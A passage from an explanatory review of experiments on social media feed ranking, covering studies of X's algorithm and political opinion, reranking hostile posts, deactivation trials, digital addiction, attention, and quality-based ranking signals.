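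These three experiments also did not specifically target hostile political posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) proposes that feeds polarize people by showing them particular polarizing posts. A feed with fewer like-minded sources can still contain many such posts, and testing the idea requires a ranking system that can recognize them.

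## Experiments run without the platforms' cooperation

Other researchers have altered people's feeds without asking a company's permission. One way is to pay users to change a setting the platform already offers, such as X's switch between ranked and chronological feeds. This needs no special software, but researchers can only compare the options the platform provides, and they mostly have to trust participants to leave the setting alone.

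Researchers can also use a browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or another web browser. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the list of posts before it reaches the screen and sends it to the researchers' server. Software there scores and reorders the posts, and the extension displays the new list. This lets researchers test rankings that no company has used, but the extensions don't work in phone apps.

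### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, the survey company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States for a study by Gauthier and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to X's ranked feed, For You, or its chronological feed, Following. They offered participants $2.50 to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks and answer a final survey. 4,965 people completed the study, and 85% said in the final survey that they had complied always or most of the time.

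Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which was X's default. Random assignment therefore produced four groups:

| Feed before the study | Assigned to ranked feed | Assigned to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 1,918 (no change) | 1,841 (algorithm switched off) |
| Chronological | 580 (algorithm switched on) | 626 (no change) |

Each row is a separate experiment. Meta's test of the chronological feed corresponds to the top row.

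Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and they gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

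Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The estimate was 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This group was three times as large, so the experiment would very probably have detected a liberal shift of 0.12 SD. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not measurably change in either experiment.

The conservative shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test these differences reliably.

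### The accounts people kept following

To find out why the two switches had different effects, the researchers compared the posts in the feeds. Some participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts from both versions of their feed. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% of those in the ranked feeds, while political activists wrote 22% of the chronological posts and 27% of the ranked ones. Ranking increased the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The conservative share increased more, but the ranked feeds still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

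The researchers then checked which accounts people followed at the end of the study. Of those who had switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups did not differ significantly in following liberal accounts. The new follows also changed what people who had switched would see with the algorithm off. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

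This suggests an explanation for the lopsided result. Someone sees a conservative activist's posts in the ranked feed and follows the activist, whose posts then keep appearing after the person switches to the chronological feed. Lum and Lazovich's simulation, described earlier, works the same way. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already have followed many such accounts, and the study found that switching the algorithm off did not lead them to unfollow any particular kind of account.

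The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so the difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. They also did not assign anyone to follow an activist, so they can't show how much the follows contributed to the shift. Some of it may have come directly from reading the ranked feed.

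### Criticisms of the X experiment

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four outside experts, who all thought the study was rigorous. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra stressed that it covered one platform for seven weeks and can't show what years of exposure would do. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that X changes its algorithm constantly, so repeating the study might give different results.

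Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo raised a problem with comparing the two switches. The positive result comes from the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in unmeasured ways, such as personality. They were somewhat older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues weighted participants so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the results held. They accept that they can't rule out unmeasured differences.

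Users of the chronological feed were probably not new to the algorithm either. The ranked feed was the default, so many must have seen it before they turned it off. Gauthier and colleagues describe their finding as an effect of "initial exposure", but many participants were probably returning to the ranked feed.

Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome doubted that the result reflects any political intention. In his view, X's algorithm promotes whatever gets engagement, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative content, and the same system could push opinion to the left in another country. Consistent with this view, the average post in the ranked feeds had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. But outsiders couldn't inspect the trained model, so they couldn't rule out a deliberate preference.

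### Moving hostile posts up or down

A ranked feed and a chronological feed differ in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts. They recruited American X users in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

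Their extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the treatment began, about a third of the posts people saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, so hostile posts made up roughly a tenth of the feed.

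The 1,256 participants took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Participants saw an ordinary feed for three days before the week-long treatment began. One experiment, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number that treated participants saw by 91%. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, that matched the participant's politics. This raised exposure by 23%.

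| Measure (all on 100-point scales) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers compare the changes in warmth after the study to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the treatment ended. The researchers didn't survey the participants again, so the change in warmth may have faded too.

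The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.1 points for the group with fewer hostile posts. In an experiment of this size, only an effect of about 2 points or more would count as statistically significant. If the true effect were 1 point, the result would usually not have been significant, and any significant estimate would have been too large. The stronger evidence is that two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. But the 91% cut in hostile posts did not clearly have a larger effect than the 23% increase, which is odd if feelings depend directly on the number of hostile posts. The intervals are wide enough for this to be chance.

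Moving the hostile posts down also reduced the amount of politics in the feed, so showing less politics of any kind might have had some of the same effect. All the participants used X on a computer and had feeds that were at least 5% political, which limits how far the result applies to others.

The draft reported no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder, covering the published version, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than nonpolitical ones. An engagement-ranking system may therefore promote hostile posts just by promoting political ones.

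Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team to move posts instead of removing them. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who praised the method but warned that no single study can settle how social media affects political attitudes. Tucker had co-led the academic side of the Meta project.

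### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for new ranking methods, and a panel of judges helped choose three. The team added two more, using a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the tone of a text. Jigsaw also paid for part of the study. The five methods were:

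- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by their average score for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted points for hostile language.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
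- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, mostly moderate with equal shares from the left and right, up to 15% of what a person saw.

The formula for *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* was

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" is an average of scores for features such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and "toxicity" is an average of scores for features such as insults and threats. Suppose a well-argued but insulting post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 on each of the other two, while a milder post scores 0.5 for bridging and 0.1 on the others. *Uprank Bridging* would put the insulting post first. With the penalties, its score falls to 0.1 and the milder post's to 0.4, so the order reverses.

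The table shows the effects compared with an ordinary feed. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking method | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
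| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

All five methods lowered the polarization index, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant. Even the largest difference between methods could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that those two are better than the others. *Diverse Approval*, the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect. It relied on a language model's predictions of what partisans would like, which the team had not systematically checked against real people's opinions.

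The estimates for the components of the polarization index are less certain than the estimate for the index itself. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points, which was not significant at the 5% level (95% interval: a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1). Neither the warmer feelings toward the other party nor the cooler feelings toward one's own were significant separately. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, empathy, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

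The time figures need some caution because the overall changes for Facebook, X and Reddit almost exactly match those the paper reports for the two *Uprank Bridging* methods combined, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A simple average of the five methods would be a gain of about 0.13 minutes a day on X, not 0.32, and losses of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. Taken separately, four of the five methods still raised use of X, but four of the five also lowered use of Facebook, so the results do not support a claim that healthier feeds generally raise engagement.

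People with altered feeds also reported worse experiences. The index is based on whether they said they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* caused most of the decline. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. Both methods also brought in posts from accounts that participants had not chosen to follow.

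#### Dropout

Many participants left before the end:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week (the study's sample) | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the November election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January 2025 | 3,739 |

The final survey therefore reached 40% of the sample, and 22% of those who had installed the extension. The researchers had hoped for about 12,000 answers. Many people misunderstood when they would be paid, which may explain why some left early.

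People in the treatment and control groups answered the later surveys at similar rates, which makes it less likely that dropout created a false effect. However, those who kept an extension for months and answered a survey in January may have reacted differently from those who left. The sample also leaned Democratic, at 62%. The experiment lasted six months, but the new rankings had been running for only three to four months by the final survey.

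### Toxic posts, Bluesky feeds and slanted videos

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid hostile posts entirely, whereas the *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* method only moved them down the feed. The 742 participants used an extension that ran on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, it hid text from the treatment group if software predicted that at least three in ten readers would call it toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and lowered the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

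An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. The toxicity of the treatment group's own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote. This supports Stray and colleagues' expectation that changing a whole platform would do more than changing individual feeds.

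The effect on time spent conflicts with the increase that Stray and colleagues found on X. This may be because hiding posts leaves less to read, while their methods replaced posts with others. The two experiments also took place years apart, under different versions of Twitter's algorithm.

Researchers can also run experiments on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one led by William Brady, who had earlier studied how people learn from likes to express outrage. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds that his team had written. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of the most prolific and toxic users.

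Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common afterward. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not change what they posted, liked or shared. In the toxicity experiment, people's own writing did change. After the election, people whose feed limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so users of a more politically mixed network might respond differently.

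Because the team wrote all three algorithms, it knew exactly how they differed. Researchers who use a company's own feed have to infer such differences from the posts.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of slanted video recommendations gave researchers even more control but was much less like ordinary use. Its four experiments measured the opinions of nearly 9,000 people on issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. The recommendations had little effect, which in so large a group is good evidence that a short session of slanted videos doesn't change most people's minds. But Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

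### Why these results and Meta's can both be right

The main results on attitudes and behavior are:

| Experiment | Treatment | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on for 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| | | Affective polarization | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off for 7 weeks | Both of the above | No significant change |
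| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down for 7 days | Warmth toward the other party | +2.1 points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added for 7 days | Warmth toward the other party | −2.5 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings for 3 to 4 months | Affective polarization | −0.027 SD |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic text hidden for 6 weeks | Toxicity of people's own posts | −25% to −30% |
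| Northwestern University | Engagement feed for 8 weeks | People's own posting, liking and sharing | No significant change |
| Liu and colleagues | Brief use of slanted recommendations | Opinions on policy | Little change |

Meta's researchers and Gauthier's team both took people off a ranked feed, and neither found a significant change in political attitudes. The conservative shift on X appeared only when people switched the algorithm on. Meta's experiments had no group that did this, so they could not have detected the effect. If people keep following the accounts that a ranked feed has shown them, switching it off might not undo any effect it had on their opinions.

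The experiments also differed in how much hostile content they removed. When Nyhan's team demoted like-minded sources on Facebook, uncivil posts fell by about one in every 300 posts shown. Piccardi's team removed nearly one post in ten from the part of the feed that people read. The two teams defined hostility differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Facebook's chronological feed reduced incivility much more than demoting like-minded sources did, but it also showed people more political and untrustworthy posts, which may have canceled out the benefit.

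Meta's chronological-feed experiments had samples slightly too small to detect an effect the size of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's, which explains why their results differ. Sample size doesn't explain the difference from Piccardi's experiment. One standard deviation of the thermometer gap was 35 points in the sample that Stray and colleagues used, so a 2-point change like Piccardi's would be about 0.06 SD, nearly twice the smallest effect the chronological-feed experiments could detect.

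The choice of platform and participants may matter here. Piccardi's team studied X users with political feeds and surveyed them the day after the treatment, while Meta's participants were ordinary Facebook and Instagram users who had used their new feeds for up to three months. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers a hint that X is different. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the treatment began, the reduction in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. But this also removed almost half the data, and leaving out only the heavier X users made no difference.

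The positive studies could also have been lucky, with true effects close to zero. Both of Piccardi's results on warmth after the study have p-values of about 0.035, so if there were no true effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 29. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, the closest thing to a repeat, also moved hostile posts down and reduced polarization by 0.042 SD after about four months. It altered feeds only on computers, so participants who also scrolled on their phones received a weaker treatment. Its result makes luck a less likely explanation, but suggests that the benefit for a typical user is smaller than Piccardi's experiment implied.

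## Effects on time, attention and wellbeing

Critics also say that feeds waste people's time and shorten their attention spans. "Attention" can mean three things in this debate: the hours people spend in an app, their ability to concentrate, and how quickly public interest moves from one topic to another. These can change independently. An app might take up more of someone's evening without making them worse at concentrating on a book the next day.

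### Hours people would rather not spend

The best-known estimate of unwanted use comes from *Digital Addiction* (2021), a paper on a 2020 experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The economists counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media use, although people use browsers for much else.

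One definition of addiction combines habit formation and self-control problems. With habit formation, using an app today makes a person want it more later. A person with a self-control problem uses the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

To test for habit formation, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Its use was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that.

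To test for self-control problems, the economists gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Most couldn't override a limit immediately. 78% of participants with the tool set limits that restricted their use, and kept those limits until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they didn't trust themselves to stop without it.

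The headline estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use comes from a model. The model assumes that the limits eliminated these problems entirely, which is conservative because any that remained would make the true figure higher. It then adds the effect of habit, which can be roughly estimated from the response to the payments. A cut of 56 minutes led to later cuts of 19 and 12 minutes. If the later cuts kept shrinking at the same rate, all the cuts, including the first, would total 1.9 times the first. A sustained cut of 22 minutes would therefore grow to about 42 minutes. The full model makes further assumptions about how people plan and gives 48 minutes, or 31% of participants' original use of roughly two and a half hours a day.

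The effect varies widely around this average. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. People can also benefit overall from an app they use too much. The brief puts the cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion a year, but cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its users.

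The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most of the six apps it covered, and it did not include TikTok. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and a tool that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. The result is still the best available measure of the unwanted use in the two-selves model described earlier. But the experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes was due to ranking rather than to infinite scroll, messages from friends or having a phone within reach.

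### Apps that users wish did not exist

Economists usually measure an app's value by asking how much money a person would want in exchange for giving it up, assuming that everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) object that people may stay partly because being the only one to leave is unpleasant. They ran experiments with college students, using real money, on both leaving alone and leaving together.

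In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone deactivate it, themselves included. The corresponding amounts for Instagram were $47 and $10. The usual measure, the payment people want for quitting alone, implies that both apps benefit their users, but the students' willingness to pay for everyone to quit implies that both make them worse off. Much of the $59 therefore compensates students for missing out on what everyone else is doing, a loss that TikTok's popularity creates.

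The students had to imagine a campus without TikTok, which few had experienced recently, and may have misjudged it. They also belong to an age group and setting where nearly everyone uses these apps. But the result helps explain why people who complain about an app keep opening it, even if they aren't addicted. The two problems could also reinforce each other. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out that if one person's overuse makes an app more attractive to their friends, the friends will use it more too, and then form their own habits.

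### Concentration

The strongest recent evidence on concentration comes from *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 467 iPhone users agreed to install an app that blocked mobile internet for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a computer. One group began immediately and the other two weeks later, so the second group served as a control for the first.

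Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. The test of sustained attention was a tedious computer task in which pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another and participants must press a key only for cities. Sustained attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of aging, or by a quarter of the difference between healthy adults and people with ADHD.

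Symptoms of depression also fell, which Castelo and colleagues describe as a larger effect than the average for antidepressants. This comparison overstates the effect because patients in drug trials don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, while participants in this trial knew it was about smartphones and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57% installed the blocking app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Those who kept the block on for at least ten days had started with better attention and mental health than the rest. The trial also removed email, news, maps and games along with social media, so ranked feeds may have had little to do with the results.

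Research on short videos is more relevant to feeds but provides much weaker evidence about causes. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies of about 98,000 people. According to Reason (2025), greater engagement with short videos correlated at −0.38 with attention and −0.41 with inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. A correlation of −0.38 means that about 62% of people with above-average engagement would have below-average attention, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The links with memory and language were weak, and there was no link with reasoning.

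Cognition was only very weakly related to how long people watched, and more strongly related to how emotionally attached they felt to the apps. If the videos reduced people's concentration, viewing time should matter more than this. Questionnaires about attachment may also pick up trouble stopping, which is close to what researchers mean by poor inhibitory control, so part of the correlation may come from measuring almost the same thing twice.

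Many of the pooled studies surveyed people only once, as esanum's *TikTok and Co* points out, so they can't show whether poor concentration or heavy use came first. People who struggle to concentrate may prefer 20-second videos. Experiments could settle this in principle, but the feared damage would take years to develop, and researchers can't assign teenagers to years of TikTok. Nearly everyone already uses these apps, so there are few non-users to compare them with. Researchers can take an app away for a few weeks, but that tests how quickly people recover from any harm, not whether the app caused it.

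Results from a long-running concentration test don't fit the common claim that everyone's attention span is collapsing. In 2024 Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues gathered three decades of results from the d2 test, in which people race to cross out certain letters among many similar ones. Adults' scores had improved, while children's had become worse in some respects. If feeds had badly damaged concentration across the population, adults' scores should have fallen too, although other changes, such as better education, could have hidden some harm.

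### How quickly public interest moves on

The public can move between topics faster even if each person concentrates as well as ever. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, measured this speed using about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag that reached Twitter's worldwide top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics peaked at about the same popularity as before, but they rose and fell faster.

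The team found similar acceleration in Google searches, Reddit discussions, forty years of movie ticket sales and a century of phrases in books. It found little or none in visits to Wikipedia pages or citations of scientific papers, perhaps because people look up these sources when they need them rather than because they are popular.

To explain the pattern, the researchers built a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention:

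growth of a topic = r × popularity × (1 − boredom − competition)

Here r is the rate at which people produce and consume posts. People imitate one another, so a new topic spreads quickly at first. Boredom then grows with the number of recent posts on the topic, and competition grows with the number of posts on other topics. With a single topic, doubling r halves the time the topic takes to rise and fall but doesn't change the height of its peak. This fits what happened on Twitter, where the number of tweets with top hashtags doubled from two million a week in late 2013 to four million at the end of 2016.

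The model does not require a ranking algorithm. Hashtags were already passing through the top 50 faster each year when Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in February 2016, and the change in books began long before the internet. Ranking did not start the acceleration, though it may have added to it since then.

Later studies support and refine the basic finding. *Successive cohorts of Twitter users show increasing activity and shrinking content horizons* (Wolf, Lorenz-Spreen and Lehmann, 2021) followed 600,000 users between 2012 and 2019. People who joined later tweeted more and dropped topics sooner. Those who had joined in 2013 kept using Twitter in much the same way, which is evidence against the idea that years on the platform gradually shorten a person's interest in each topic. The acceleration seems to have come mostly from new and more active users. But the sample left out anyone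 who had quit before 2019, and Wolf and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause.

Brannon and Roy (2024), in *The speed of news in Twitter (X) versus radio*, compared tweets with transcripts of American talk radio from six months spread over 2019 to 2021. Across 1,694 news events, discussion on Twitter rose and faded faster than on radio. It was also more negative and outraged, though the outrage passed sooner. The main exception was the start of the pandemic, which ordinary users kept discussing because it was affecting their lives. Ranking is only one of many differences between Twitter and radio, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. For example, anyone can tweet within seconds of an event, while a radio host may have to wait for the next day's show.

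### Quitting Facebook and Instagram

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay people to leave a platform for a while and compare them with people who keep using it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an influential one with 2,844 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. A similar study followed in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Meta and its academic partners ran a much larger one in 2020, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) describes another from the 2022 French presidential election.

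| People who left Facebook | Time away | Mood or wellbeing | News knowledge | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 4 weeks | +0.09 SD | Lower | Lower |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 1 week | Better | Lower | Higher (ethnic) |
| United States, 2020 | 6 weeks | +0.06 SD | No significant change overall | Close to zero |
| France, 2022 | About 3 weeks | +0.05 SD | Lower | No significant change |

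People felt slightly better in all four experiments. The 2020 experiment gives the most reliable estimate because it was about 20 times larger than any before it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers paid 27% of nearly 20,000 Facebook users $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone would feel they were in the same kind of study. The six-week group scored 0.06 standard deviations better than the rest on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological intervention improves mood by 0.27 standard deviations.

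A parallel experiment with more than 15,000 Instagram users found a gain of 0.041 SD, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Phone records from both experiments help explain why the effects were so small. Participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The results therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with those other apps.

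Cutting back on smartphone use may work better than quitting completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for one hour less each day. Four months later, the benefits had lasted better among those who had only cut back, although the trial relied on self-reported phone use.

People who leave Facebook generally learn less about the news. In France, those who had left were worse at identifying which of 12 headlines were real, and messages encouraging some of them to look for reliable news elsewhere did little to help. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports no significant change in overall knowledge in the larger American experiment. Two effects may have offset each other, since people who left seemed to know less general news but may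 also have believed less misinformation.

The results on polarization differ. SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* notes that the contrast struck Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both American studies. Part of the contrast comes from what the studies measured. In 2018, people's views on policy clearly moved closer together, but affective polarization didn't fall significantly. The 2020 experiment found almost no effect on either kind of polarization, though it was large enough to detect an effect of the size found in 2018. Either Facebook mattered less to people's views during a presidential race they were hearing about everywhere, or the smaller study overestimated the effect.

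In Bosnia, people who left Facebook became more hostile to other ethnic groups. One possible reason, relayed by Arceneaux and colleagues, is that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other groups expressing regret about the war, while those who left talked mostly with people of their own ethnicity. If so, Facebook's effect on hostility depends partly on whom its users would otherwise talk to.

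These experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking, because participants lost the whole app, including their groups, event invitations and friends' photographs. Piccardi's and Stray's teams ran experiments that changed only the feed, which isolates the effect better, and found no lasting effect on mood or wellbeing.

### The dispute over adolescents

By one index, young Americans' emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge hold smartphones and social media largely responsible, partly because of the timing. The best causal evidence for their view comes from Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), who compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005 and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Facebook had no News Feed then, so a ranking algorithm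 can't have been the cause. A more likely explanation is that students compared themselves with their classmates.

The psychologist Candice Odgers and other skeptics reply that most of the evidence is correlational and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more. Their best evidence is that the correlations are small. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt and Twenge often agree with the skeptics about the size of a correlation but not about what it means. They object that this average combines boys with girls and social media with television, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

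The American and French deactivation experiments included only adults. Their closest evidence about teenagers is a result from 2020, in which women aged 18 to 24 seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

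## Changes to ranking that have been tried

Most of the experiments described so far removed something, such as the algorithm, hostile posts or the whole app. Platforms have more often added a factor to the ranking score, usually an estimate of a post's quality or of whether people are glad they saw it. Some have also let users or outsiders change the ranking, or made posts harder to share.

### Quality scores and surveys

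*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what seven large platforms had learned about ranking with signals other than engagement. It draws on a one-day workshop with platform staff and academics, and on published and leaked documents. Outsiders can't check some of the workshop's claims because the companies never released the data.

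A quality score, such as a clickbait label from paid reviewers or software, is the same for every viewer. In a survey, the platform instead asks one viewer about a particular post, for example whether it was worth their time. Few people see each survey, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and adds the prediction to the post's ranking score. These predictions can be rough. On one platform they had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, explaining only 4% of the variation. But when Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers in its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

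Survey answers depend heavily on the question. People may like a post and still doubt that it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A platform can try different wordings until users appear to endorse a decision it has already made.

Favoring higher-quality posts in ranking can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy", watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test, removing several quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active.

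The likely explanation is that clickbait lengthens today's visit but makes later visits less likely. Suppose it raises daily viewing from 40 to 40.4 minutes per person but drives away 3% of users over a year. Of 1,000 users, 970 would remain, and total viewing would fall from 40,000 minutes a day to 39,188. A two-week test would detect the extra viewing but end before most of those users had left.

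The platform loses at first, and the losses last for publishers who depend on clickbait. Creators can game a quality score by copying the traits that raters or software reward. Surveys are harder to game because the platform picks respondents at random, though creators can still try to influence the data the prediction model uses.

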